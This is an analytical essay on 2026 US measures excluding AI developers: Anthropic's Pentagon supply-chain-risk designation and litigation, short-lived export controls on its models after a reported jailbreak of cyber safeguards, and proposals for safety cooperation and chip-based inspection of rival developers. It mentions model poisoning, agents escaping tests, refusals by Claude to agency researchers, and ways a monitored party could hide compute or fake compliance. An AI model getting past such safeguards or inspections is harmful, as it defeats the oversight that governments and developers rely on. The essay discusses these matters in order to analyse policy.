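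In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law doesn't anticipate. The weapons argument bears on loss of control, since an unreliable model in charge of weapons could kill people nobody meant to kill. The surveillance argument is mostly about civil liberties.

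Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February 2026 and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise Hegseth would declare the company a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential.

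Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some other agencies. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

Taken literally, Hegseth's announcement would have cut Anthropic off from Amazon and Google, which are Pentagon contractors and run the data centres that Claude depends on. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress called that prospect the "commercial equivalent of the death penalty" (Gates, 2026, in *Legal Report*). The ban would have stopped Anthropic from buying computing power as well as from selling to the government. But the formal designations a few days later covered only work for the Pentagon, and the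 government eventually conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for the wider ban.

### The Pentagon's case and Anthropic's answer

The Pentagon mainly argues that elected leaders and the military, not a software supplier, should decide how to fight within the law. Its spokesman said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If so, the limits would not have prevented anything the Pentagon planned to do, and officials were objecting to a private company having any say at all.

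Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, gave a more practical reason. He said Anthropic had offered to allow exceptions to its limits only if the Pentagon called it for approval in real time, and that this arrangement could get people killed during a battle. Michael also worried that Anthropic might alter a model to make it refuse orders. He pointed to an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation abroad, which media reports identified as the January capture of Venezuela's president.

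Anthropic called the episode a misunderstanding. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that he had no objection to Claude's use in the operation. The company also showed that it could not change or switch off a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and that the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each new version before using it. Anthropic offered to help the Pentagon move to a different supplier if it wanted one.

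Both sides agree that the Pentagon may buy from whomever it likes. The principle that a supplier shouldn't decide how the military lawfully uses its product therefore justifies dropping Anthropic, but it doesn't by itself justify a designation, which also restricts other companies' use of Claude. The Pentagon's narrower argument for the designation is that contractors' products could bring Claude, and Anthropic's limits on its use, back into the military.

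### Two statutes and opposite rulings

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws at once. Quartz reports that the Pentagon had never before used the designation against an American company. Section 3252 of the US military code covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, also the basis of the order against DeepSeek, covers "any person" who might sabotage or "manipulate" a product. Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts.

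| | Section 3252 | 2018 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct counts | An adversary's | Anyone's |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Early ruling | Blocked the designation, 26 March | Left the designation in force, 8 April |
| Main ruling | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful, 25 September |
| Position in late November | Permanently blocked | In force while Anthropic seeks a rehearing |

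In March, the California judge Lin (2026) temporarily blocked Trump's order and Hegseth's measures but left the Pentagon free to move to other suppliers. She wrote that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude" (Fortune, 2026).

Two weeks later the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judges interfering in how the Pentagon gets AI during the war with Iran, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026). The court did agree to speed up the case.

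In August Lin ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a fair chance to respond, and gone beyond what section 3252 allows. By then the government had stopped claiming that Anthropic could interfere with a model during an operation. It argued instead that the company might "poison" a future version, but Lin thought many other suppliers could do that just as easily. She noted that Michael had emailed Amodei the day after the designation to say that they were "very close" to a deal. Lin left the remedy to a separate order, and Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* describes the result as a permanent injunction.

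On 3 September Michael posted that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). He was right about the designation under the 2018 Act, which Lin's ruling didn't affect.

The D.C. Circuit upheld that designation by two votes to one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that a company can "manipulate" its product without a bad motive, because the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why". Anthropic can't alter an installed model, but its training shapes how each new version behaves, and the Pentagon will need new versions. The majority also found that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the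 law covers deceptive acts, not a supplier's open enforcement of its terms.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, 2026).

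### Eighteen days of export controls

In a directive of 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a possible jailbreak of the models' cyber safeguards. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) describes the directive as the first US export control on a model instead of on the chips that train it. The department lifted the controls on 30 June.

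The government has a better case here than in the Pentagon dispute. Graylin and Rosenwasser oppose the controls, but they accept that a model this good at hacking could help a hostile actor attack banks or infrastructure if its guardrails failed. Withholding the model can also work, because Anthropic keeps the weights on servers it controls. In an essay that month, Amodei had endorsed giving the government power to block unsafe releases, though he had in mind mandatory tests before release.

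Restricting access by nationality was a strange response to a jailbreak, since an American criminal could use the same trick. Anthropic couldn't tell its users apart by nationality, which made the measure fit the danger better than the department's wording did. The wording could also have obstructed a repair, because it covered foreign engineers at American developers, who may have included some of the people best placed to fix the jailbreak. Graylin and Rosenwasser claim that it locked out most of the developers' engineers, but the figure they cite, that up to 70% of technical staff at the leading laboratories are foreign-born, includes people who have become citizens. The directive's literal wording also covered the British government's testers, unless the department made an exception for them.

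### How foreign developers and buyers responded

Graylin and Rosenwasser say that the "market's reply" came the next day, which would be 13 June, when Z.ai released GLM-5.2. CAISI's assessment gives the release date as 16 June. The two dates might refer to different steps, such as an announcement and the publication of the weights. On either date, Z.ai had no time to train a model in response to the controls and could at most have changed the timing of the launch and the advertising.

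The Japanese developer Sakana evidently expected buyers to worry about export controls, since it advertised its Fugu Ultra model as offering frontier capability "without the risk of export controls". Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen at about the same time. Even Palantir, an American defence contractor, advised customers around the world to use open-weight models to "control their fate".

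None of this shows how many customers switched. Graylin and Rosenwasser cite the rise of Chinese open-weight models on OpenRouter, from less than 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of use among the top models in 2026. But an 18-day cut-off in June can't be the main cause of a rise that took more than a year and a half. RUSI argues that cut-offs like this push other countries towards open-weight models, which bears on (c). This is plausible but unproven.

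### Did a rival accept looser terms?

OpenAI replaced Anthropic almost at once. Within hours of Hegseth's announcement, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had a deal to put the company's models on the Pentagon's classified network. According to Gates, Altman said that the agreement included "human responsibility for the use of force" and prohibitions on domestic mass surveillance. He also promised technical safeguards.

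It is less clear that OpenAI's terms were looser. Amodei told his staff that the safeguards in the deal were "safety theater", but he had just lost the business to OpenAI. Altman's description isn't neutral either. On weapons, his wording does seem weaker than Anthropic's, because a commander can be responsible for a weapon that picks its own targets. But Anthropic's limits were only contractual, and a working technical safeguard could restrain the Pentagon more than a clause it might ignore. Altman also revised the deal within days, after heavy criticism.

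The effect on catastrophic risk depends mainly on whether a less reliable model ends up controlling weapons with less supervision. Replacing Claude with OpenAI's models makes such use safer only if OpenAI's models are more reliable, and neither the Pentagon nor OpenAI seems to have claimed that they are.

### Whether the government kept testing Anthropic's models

The designation mostly didn't stop the government from examining Anthropic's models, which were among the most capable in the world. Anthropic briefed senior officials from several agencies about its Mythos model before making it available outside the company in April, and later gave government partners access, according to evidence that the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted as unrebutted. News reports in the court record said that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using it. This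 was mostly practical use rather than safety testing. Better evidence that the government could still examine the models comes from CAISI, which included Mythos Preview in the comparison tests it published in July.

Early in March the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American nuclear arsenal, sent Anthropic stop-work orders and told its own teams to pause projects that used Claude. An agency with that expertise could help a developer prevent its models from assisting nuclear weapons programmes. But it's unclear from the ruling whether the paused projects included any such work, and Lin blocked Trump's order a few weeks later. The loss of the Pentagon's own tests is more lasting, since the Pentagon has no reason to test new versions of a model it no longer uses.

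The June controls probably improved visibility (d), because Anthropic agreed to cooperate more closely with the government to get the controls lifted. The designation would have been much worse for visibility if it had driven every agency away.

### Anthropic's growth

The Pentagon agreement was small for Anthropic. It was worth at most $100 million a year on average, while the company estimated that the full set of restrictions could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Anthropic must therefore have expected at least $2 billion in revenue that year, and the agreement was at most 5% of it. (The estimate was part of Anthropic's argument in court, so the company had a reason to make it large.)

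Most of the feared damage would have come from other customers. More than a hundred businesses asked Anthropic about the government's measures in the first weeks. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

The losses seem to have been limited after that. The government told Lin that Anthropic's valuation had risen and that the company hadn't lost its federal contracts, and Lin attributed this to her March injunction. But the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* says the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with the company, so it isn't clear what happened to the $200 million agreement. One of Anthropic's critics thought the company was winning the commercial race by September.

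The measures therefore had little visible effect on Anthropic's speed. Conner's scenario, in which Anthropic loses its data centres, remains conjecture because the government never enforced the wider ban. The surviving designation could still harm Anthropic. Mondaq reports that the Pentagon had set itself a 30 September deadline to end all its dealings with the company, although contractors need to remove Claude only if a contracting officer tells them to in writing.

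### What punishing a limit teaches other developers

The most common objection to the designation is that it discourages other developers from setting limits. Suppose that keeping a limit is worth B to a developer, counting the customers and staff it attracts and the accidents it avoids. The limit costs the developer a government contract worth 100, and there is a chance p that the government also designates it a risk, which costs a further 2,000. The developer gains by keeping the limit only if

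B > 100 + 2,000p.

These costs, in millions of dollars, roughly match one year's value of the Pentagon agreement and the low end of Anthropic's estimate. If B is 300, the developer keeps the limit as long as p is below 10%. Before 2026, an American company could reasonably have put p close to zero. If the courts, by blocking the wider ban, have cut the cost of a designation to 500, the developer keeps the limit as long as p is below 40%. The outcome of Anthropic's lawsuits therefore matters to developers that have never dealt with the Pentagon.

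Henderson raised the same objection in her dissent. She warned that, under the majority's reading, Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk being designated too. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* also says that the ruling could reach other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with what the government wants to do.

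The two courts also disagree about what the government punished. If the government punished Anthropic's public criticism, as Lin found, a developer can protect itself by keeping its limits and not talking about them, which leaves outsiders knowing less. If the government punished Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, as the D.C. Circuit found, a developer can protect itself only by dropping the limit.

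One part of the appeals court's reasoning relates to catastrophic risk. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) notes that the evidence against Anthropic included Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency. Lin's ruling describes a similar incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial version. The blocked questions were presumably about dangerous diseases, and a safeguard against biological weapons should refuse such questions from strangers. If these refusals count against a supplier, it has a reason to weaken the safeguard. But it could also leave the public version alone and work with the agency until legitimate researchers can get their answers, as Anthropic did.

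There is no documented case of a developer dropping a safety limit because of the designation, and Anthropic kept both of its limits. The evidence for a wider effect is mainly predictions. In one brief, 38 employees of major AI companies told the court that the measures threatened to "chill open deliberation" about catastrophic misuse. Any effect of the designation would also be hard to separate from the effect of Hegseth's January memo, which requires "any lawful use" language in all of the Pentagon's AI contracts. A company that drops its limits to win one of these contracts may be seeking revenue rather than acting out of fear of a designation.

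Anthropic weakened one safety commitment on 24 February, the day of Hegseth's ultimatum, when it replaced its promise to pause development. The company gave competition as its reason, and the new policy is too long to have been written in a day, so the ultimatum probably didn't prompt the change, despite the suspicious timing.

Customers can also reward a developer for limiting how its models are used. Gates reports that at least 1.5 million people stopped using ChatGPT after OpenAI took the Pentagon deal. This reaction raises B, and it may explain why Altman was so quick to say that OpenAI's agreement contained similar prohibitions.

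The June controls created better incentives, because Anthropic got its models back by strengthening their safeguards. Those stronger safeguards are the only change in safety practice that either exclusion clearly produced. Graylin and Rosenwasser say that the government also extended the restrictions to OpenAI's GPT-5.6, so OpenAI had a reason to improve too. But a developer that discovers a jailbreak itself may be tempted not to report it if doing so could take a flagship model offline for weeks. The government could remove much of that temptation by giving developers that promptly report a flaw a short time to fix it before ordering a shutdown.

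## Sharing safety methods, standards and monitoring with a shut-out developer

A government that bans DeepSeek's products still benefits if DeepSeek's models refuse to help with a biological attack. It could share safety methods with DeepSeek, agree on common standards or arrange inspections while keeping the ban. The more this cooperation continues despite exclusion, the less harm exclusion does under (b) and (d).

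### Nuclear locks and the experts behind them

A permissive action link (PAL) is a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from going off unless someone enters the right code. In the early 1960s the United States shared basic PAL designs with the Soviet Union. It did so to protect itself, because a Soviet weapon that went off by accident, or on the orders of a rogue officer, could have started a war.

The United States hasn't always been so forthcoming. *Keep your enemies safer* (Ding, 2024) compares its dealings with the Soviet Union, China, Pakistan and post-Soviet Russia, and argues that how much it shared depended in large part on how complex the technology was. A country can share a simple device just by describing it. Once Soviet engineers knew that a coded lock was practical and roughly how it worked, they could build their own. The early PALs were also simple enough to explain without revealing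 secrets about the weapons, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025), which draws on Ding's work.

Sharing complex safety technology requires sustained contact between experts. Much of the knowledge is tacit, so people learn it by working together and struggle to write it down. Experts who know each other can also better judge how much they can explain without revealing secrets. After the Soviet Union collapsed, American and Russian weapons laboratories worked together for years on the complex task of securing Russian nuclear material. RAND, an American research organisation, thinks that earlier contact helped. According to its *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a lack of earlier contact hindered sharing with China and Pakistan, even though circumstances tended to favour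 it.

Four countries are too few to show whether contact between experts led to the sharing, and Pakistan's case has another possible explanation. American policymakers feared that better locks would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons at a higher state of readiness, which could have increased the overall risk. Friendlier relations might also explain both the contact and the sharing. But relations alone can't easily explain why the United States helped the Soviet Union, its main enemy, with a lock in the 1960s and later failed to help China, when the two countries were on better terms.

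Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, recalls that the United States and China began to cooperate on nuclear science, power and civil safety soon after their political opening in the early 1970s. So if a lack of contact prevented the sharing of PALs, the missing contact was presumably between the people who worked on weapons. Meetings between other experts may not be a substitute for it.

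Such relationships take a long time to build. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes a Stanford programme that worked with Chinese experts from 2014 to 2020 on dangers such as nuclear terrorism and relied on much older ties between scientists. Rivalry has since derailed official cooperation on nuclear security, according to NTI (2026), an American nonprofit. Experts from the two countries still met in July 2026, at a centre outside Beijing that China and the United States had jointly opened ten years earlier. Contact between experts can therefore survive a political breakdown, at least in a reduced form. An AI safety programme that began only after a crisis would have no such history to rely on.

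### Which AI safety methods need more than a description

Ding's distinction applies fairly well to AI. The table sorts some common safety methods by how much of each a competent team could reproduce from a written description.

| Method | What a description gives | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| A rule for when to delay a release | Everything | Any reason to obey the rule |
| A form for reporting incidents | Everything | Any reason to fill it in honestly |
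| Keeping dangerous material out of the training data | The general approach | The list of what to remove, which is sensitive |
| A filter that blocks dangerous questions | The design | Examples of real attacks, which the team needs to tune it |
| A test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon | The procedure | The questions, the correct answers and the judgement to interpret the results |
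| Protecting weights from spies | The principles | The details of working defences, which have to stay secret |

Fully explaining either of the last two methods would reveal something dangerous, as would fully explaining a complex nuclear lock. The methods at the top of the table need no contact.

Safety tools are easier to share for AI than for nuclear technology in one respect, because people can copy software without understanding it. UK AISI, for example, publishes its testing framework, Inspect, for anyone to download, so a Chinese developer can run it without meeting the engineers who wrote it. But a low score could mean that the model is harmless or that the tester did a poor job, and the user can't tell which from the score alone. Bucknall and colleagues mention that simply telling models to "think step by step" greatly improved their performance on many tasks. A tester who doesn't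 know the latest tricks of this kind will underestimate what a model can do, and working with other testers is one of the best ways to learn them.

Exclusion interferes more with safety help that depends on direct contact than with published methods, which are the easiest to pass on. American export rules generally don't cover published information, so Anthropic can post a safety method online and Z.ai can use it. But sending unpublished software directly to Z.ai, which is on the Entity List, could require a licence. Universities may also tell their researchers to check foreign collaborators against sanctions lists and export controls.

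Chinese developers don't seem to be short of published ideas, since they can already read about filters, staged releases and tests for dangerous capabilities. If a developer doesn't use these methods, sending it another paper will probably achieve little. Expert contact would mainly help developers that already want to be careful but don't know how to do the difficult parts.

### Four areas in which rivals might cooperate

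Bucknall and colleagues asked which kinds of technical safety work rival countries could do together at an acceptable risk. They worry that cooperation could improve AI capabilities (everyone's, or especially a rival's), leak sensitive information, or give a hostile partner a chance to do harm. They applied these concerns to four areas:

| Area | Example | Capability gains | Leaked secrets | Openings for harm |
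|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification, meaning ways to check claims about AI | Proving how much computing power a training run used | Unlikely for most claims | Inspectors could learn about a data centre's chips and security | A hidden flaw could let one side fake compliance |
| Protocols and best practices | A common definition of an AI incident | Minimal | Avoidable if the parties stick to shared knowledge | Little, though states may bend standards to suit themselves |
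| Infrastructure | A shared computing cluster for safety research | Possible, because the cluster has other uses | Possible if it builds on national systems | A partner could misuse the chips or plant a backdoor |
| Evaluations, meaning tests of models | A joint test of hacking ability | Test methods could help a rival improve its own models | Serious for tests of hacking or weapons | Small for shared questions, larger for access to each other's models |

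They conclude that cooperation is easier on verification research and protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations, though they don't advise against cooperating on the latter two. They also suggest ways to reduce the dangers, such as developing verification tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws, so that neither of two cooperating countries could easily hide a way to cheat.

This ranking covers only the risks of cooperation, and the paper states that it doesn't investigate the benefits. Protocols look safe largely because the parties exchange so little. For example, an agreement between two governments on what counts as an AI incident makes systems safer only if developers then report incidents they would otherwise have hidden.

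The omission matters even more for evaluations. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals could avoid leaking secrets by testing whether models give false or biased answers. Such tests would be safe enough, but they have little to do with catastrophe. Governments are least willing to share the tests that matter most for catastrophic risk, those on hacking and biological weapons. The United States and Britain can run many of those tests on Chinese open-weight models without the developer's help, so joint tests would add most for unreleased models.

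American and Chinese researchers write more AI papers together than researchers from any other two countries. In 2017 China overtook Britain as the most common foreign partner of American researchers on AI safety, although most American safety papers have no foreign author. The data leave out 2023 and 2024 because the records for those years were incomplete. They therefore mostly cover the years before the United States began controlling chip exports in October 2022, and can't show whether joint research has survived exclusion.

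### Whether safety help makes a rival more dangerous

RAND's advice is more cautious. It suggests that American officials avoid technical cooperation with China and instead discuss risk management, incident reporting and "red lines", meaning thresholds at which a system's abilities or behaviour call for more concern. RAND thinks even regular meetings that only repeat points of agreement could be useful, because experts would get to know each other before a crisis.

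It gives three examples of safety methods that can also make systems more capable:

- Developers use human ratings of a model's answers to train it. This can teach a model to behave well, but it works just as well for teaching Communist Party ideology.
- A test of hacking ability can become training material for a better hacker.
- Research into how models work internally has occasionally led to more efficient designs, which are especially useful to a developer that can't buy enough chips.

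RAND also worries that "seatbelts and brakes" could encourage Chinese organisations to drive faster. This resembles the fear about Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Suppose a safety method cuts the chance of disaster each time someone uses a system by a fraction r, and the added confidence multiplies the number of uses by k. The total risk rises if

k(1 − r) > 1.

A safety method that halves the danger of each use of an AI system but triples the number of uses raises the total risk by half. If the method cuts the danger by 90%, use would have to grow more than tenfold to raise the total risk.

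How much sharing a safety method would increase use depends on the method. A model that refuses dangerous biological questions is no more attractive to an army than one that answers them, so sharing that safeguard should have almost no seatbelt effect. A method that makes agents follow orders more reliably could lead an army to put them in charge of weapons, but it would also reduce the danger of losing control of them, so its net effect is harder to predict. American developers could therefore share safeguards against misuse first. For a Chinese company that publishes its weights, the most useful safeguards would change the model itself, for example by keeping dangerous knowledge out of its training data.

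One objection to RAND's caution is that China's researchers will discover most of the same methods anyway. RAND accepts this but replies that even a few months' lead could matter if AI progress becomes much faster. That is a good reason to withhold methods that also improve capability, but if a method only prevents misuse, delaying it for several months hurts everyone.

RAND's advice may also conflict with Ding's argument. If sharing complex safety methods requires sustained contact between technical experts, meetings about risk management may connect the wrong people. The officials who negotiate a definition of an AI incident are unlikely to be the engineers who know how to stop an agent from escaping a test. Governments could address this by sending engineers to the meetings and limiting what the engineers may discuss.

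Information could also flow to the United States. When RAND's article was published in January 2025, all three Chinese regulations on AI systems required some form of incident reporting. American officials were still debating how a reporting system should work, and could have learned from China's mistakes.

### What Chinese developers have promised and published

At an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to set limits on how dangerous their models could become and to plan what they would do if a model crossed one. Z.ai was the only Chinese frontier developer among them. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that the organisers had approached other Chinese companies beforehand.

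In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a domestic set of AI Safety Commitments announced by a think tank under China's industry ministry. Like the companies at Seoul, they promised to search their models for severe threats by attacking them as an adversary would, to be open about what the models can do, and to set up safety teams. Some of the wording is identical, and Singer thinks the Seoul text directly inspired the Chinese one. The Chinese version adds more on data security and has a line on open-source models. But it doesn't share the Seoul text's focus on red lines and what to do when a model reaches them, which is the part most relevant to catastrophe.

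Singer argues that the ministry's backing gives the Chinese commitments extra weight, because earlier pledges from the same industry alliance foreshadowed binding regulations. In January 2025, he hoped that more Chinese companies would sign the Seoul text and publish safety frameworks, which explain how a developer will identify and manage severe risks.

The companies' later record is poor. None of Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek had published a safety framework by 3 June 2026, the evidence cut-off for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, asked seven experts to grade nine companies on 37 indicators. The table shows the overall grades from the last two editions and two of the six subject grades.

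| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Risk assessment | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C+ | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D | D- | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F | D- |
| xAI | D | F | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F | F |

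The risk assessment grade covers how a company has tested its current models for dangerous abilities, including whether it let outsiders test them before release. All three Chinese companies failed, which fits Z.ai's later silence about GLM-5.2's hacking ability and safeguards.

The experts considered Z.ai more transparent than the other Chinese companies and credited it with having ways to respond to incidents and to manage threats from models it uses internally. Alibaba disclosed more than the other Chinese companies about its models' tendency to misbehave. But the experts thought the Chinese companies' grades mostly reflected Chinese regulation rather than safety leadership of their own. They described leaving the most extreme risks entirely to the government as "complete passivity".

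Some of these grades may be too low. The index relies on public documents and a survey, which Z.ai answered but Alibaba and DeepSeek apparently did not. A company that tests carefully but discloses nothing would therefore score badly, and outsiders could not tell it from a careless one. The index also leaves out Moonshot.

### Did exclusion change what they do?

Z.ai's timeline seems at first to count against exclusion. The company signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024. Signatories without a safety framework agreed to publish one by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The US put Z.ai on the Entity List in January 2025, and almost sixteen months after the Paris deadline the company still hadn't published a framework. Perhaps it saw no point in keeping a promise to foreigners when Washington had just blacklisted it.

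Mistral's record casts doubt on this explanation. The French company also signed at Seoul and has faced no comparable exclusion, yet in 2026 the institute's experts still had to ask it to publish a full framework. Mistral's overall score was the lowest of the nine. Z.ai also answered the institute's survey more than a year after it was blacklisted, so it hadn't stopped talking to foreigners about safety.

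The change in grades is also weak evidence about the effect of shutting a developer out. Z.ai's and DeepSeek's grades fell between the two editions, but so did those of OpenAI and xAI, which no government had shut out on a comparable scale. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked xAI's Grok for only a few weeks. The institute also added two indicators, on major incidents and military use, so some grades could have changed without any change in what the companies did. Both editions came out long after Z.ai was blacklisted, so comparing them can't show the blacklisting's immediate effect.

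Anthropic kept its C+ in the index after the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk in March 2026. The index used evidence from before the June export controls, so it can't show whether the stronger safeguards that Anthropic then agreed to would have improved its grade. The experts criticised Anthropic for weakening its promise to pause, but OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had retreated in similar ways without being shut out.

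More reliable grades still wouldn't show whether exclusion changes a developer's safety practices. The US government put Z.ai on the Entity List over its alleged role in China's military modernisation, not its safety practices. Chinese developers also share a government, a business model based on open weights, and a shortage of chips, any of which could explain why their grades are similar. A convincing study would follow several developers from before their exclusion until well afterwards and compare them with similar developers that stayed in the market. Ideally, the graders wouldn't know which developers had been excluded, although that would be hard to arrange with companies as well known as DeepSeek.

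The evidence is therefore consistent with exclusion having no effect, a modest harmful effect or a small beneficial one. It counts against the claim that exclusion has made Z.ai the most careless developer, since unexcluded companies in America and France scored lower than Z.ai. It also counts against the claim that exclusion has pushed Z.ai or DeepSeek to publish what foreign governments might want to see.

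### Chips in exchange for inspection

Some proposals would use trade to reward whole countries for safety. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager and colleagues, 2023) suggests that an international organisation should certify states, instead of individual companies, by checking whether each state oversees its AI developers to an agreed standard. Other states would refuse to import goods made using AI from an uncertified state, and could also refuse to sell it chips.

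Certifying states is more practical than certifying companies, because an international body couldn't easily send inspectors into every company but could check that each country's own regulator does so. However, a developer's access would then no longer depend on its own conduct. If China lost its certificate, a careful Chinese developer would lose access along with the careless ones. The careful developer could regain access only by persuading the Chinese government to regulate its competitors better.

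Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a similar design based on chips. An international agency would certify each country's regulation of frontier AI, and only certified countries could import the most advanced chips. Governments could likewise refuse to let a domestic developer gather enough chips for a large training run unless it accepts oversight. Belfield thinks chips suit this purpose better than nuclear materials do, because many steps in chip production depend on one to three companies, while each item that the nuclear export regime controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

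Domestic oversight would become stricter in stages. Developers would first tell their government about a large training run before starting it, and later submit a risk assessment. They would protect the weights against theft. Auditors would receive reports on how the largest data centres use their chips, and regulators could eventually block a model's release if independent tests found it unsafe.

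Belfield describes a way to check the reports on chips without reading anyone's data. An auditor sends a mathematical puzzle to chips chosen at random. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with a training run that the developer never declared. If a fraction h of a data centre's chips is secretly busy, n such challenges catch at least one of them with probability

1 − (1 − h)^n.

If 1% of the chips are being used to cheat, 300 challenges have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. This assumes that a busy chip always fails to answer. It also covers only data centres that the auditor knows about, so sending more challenges to a site in Shanghai would not reveal a hidden cluster in Inner Mongolia.

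The design also relies on computing power as a sign of danger. Belfield uses 10^26 operations as the threshold for extra scrutiny and expects it to rise. No released Chinese model was thought to have reached that level by October 2026, so inspectors would have had no reason to examine the training of Kimi K3, despite its hacking ability. Belfield says his scenarios would be much less compelling if better methods or training spread over many sites made huge clusters unnecessary. Chinese developers have strong reasons to pursue both.

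An inspector who wanted to know whether a shut-out developer was safe would need:

- the number and location of its chips, including any that it rents abroad;
- notice of its large training runs and records of how it used its chips;
- access to unreleased models, with their outer filters switched off;
- records of accidents and near misses in training and testing;
- evidence that spies and thieves can't easily take its weights;
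- staff who can speak freely without losing their jobs.

The last requirement would be difficult for the Chinese companies, since the Future of Life Institute found no clear whistleblowing channel at Z.ai, Alibaba or DeepSeek. Exclusion also makes the first requirement harder to meet. If Moonshot had trained a model on restricted Nvidia chips rented in Malaysia, an honest declaration would expose its supplier to American penalties and might put Moonshot itself on the Entity List. A developer that has worked around a ban needs a promise that inspectors won't pass what they learn to the officials who enforce the ban.

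A country that permanently excludes a developer has no leverage to make it accept inspection, because the developer would have to reveal its best models and its chip supply to foreigners and would still not get the chips. The developer might accept inspection anyway if its own government ordered it or customers in other countries asked for it, but the country that excluded it would have no influence over either.

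An offer of American chips also loses value each year if Huawei's chips improve. Belfield's scheme depends on a few suppliers following common rules, and a Chinese supplier outside the scheme would break their control over the chip supply. A government that plans to trade chips for inspections therefore has a reason to make the offer while Chinese developers still badly want American chips.

### The case for denial over inspection

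The case against such a trade is that inspection might not work, whereas a lack of chips slows a developer whether or not it is honest. Bucknall and colleagues favour cooperation on verification research, but the weaknesses they report in the methods support this case. They say that hardware that could verify computing use is at an early stage and would need to withstand physical tampering. They call mathematical proofs that a system meets its specification "severely underdeveloped" and inadequate for language models and complex agents. A rival that helps to build the checking tools might also plant a flaw that lets it feign compliance.

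Britain's experience with Huawei partly supports the sceptics, since inspectors with unusual access found many faults that the company was slow to fix. A false sense of security could be worse than ignorance if it led a government to release chips it would otherwise have withheld.

Whether to accept an imperfect inspection depends on how much the chips add to the risk. Let A be the increase in risk from the developer's faster progress, B the reduction from the safety measures it promises, and s the chance that it keeps its promise. The trade is better than denial if

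sB > A.

If the chips add 2 percentage points to the risk and the safety measures would remove 5, the trade is worthwhile only if the developer is more than 40% likely to keep its word. Better inspection raises that likelihood because the developer expects to lose its chips if it cheats. Nobody knows either number for DeepSeek, but inspection can be far from perfect and still be worth having if the measures would remove much more risk than the chips would add.

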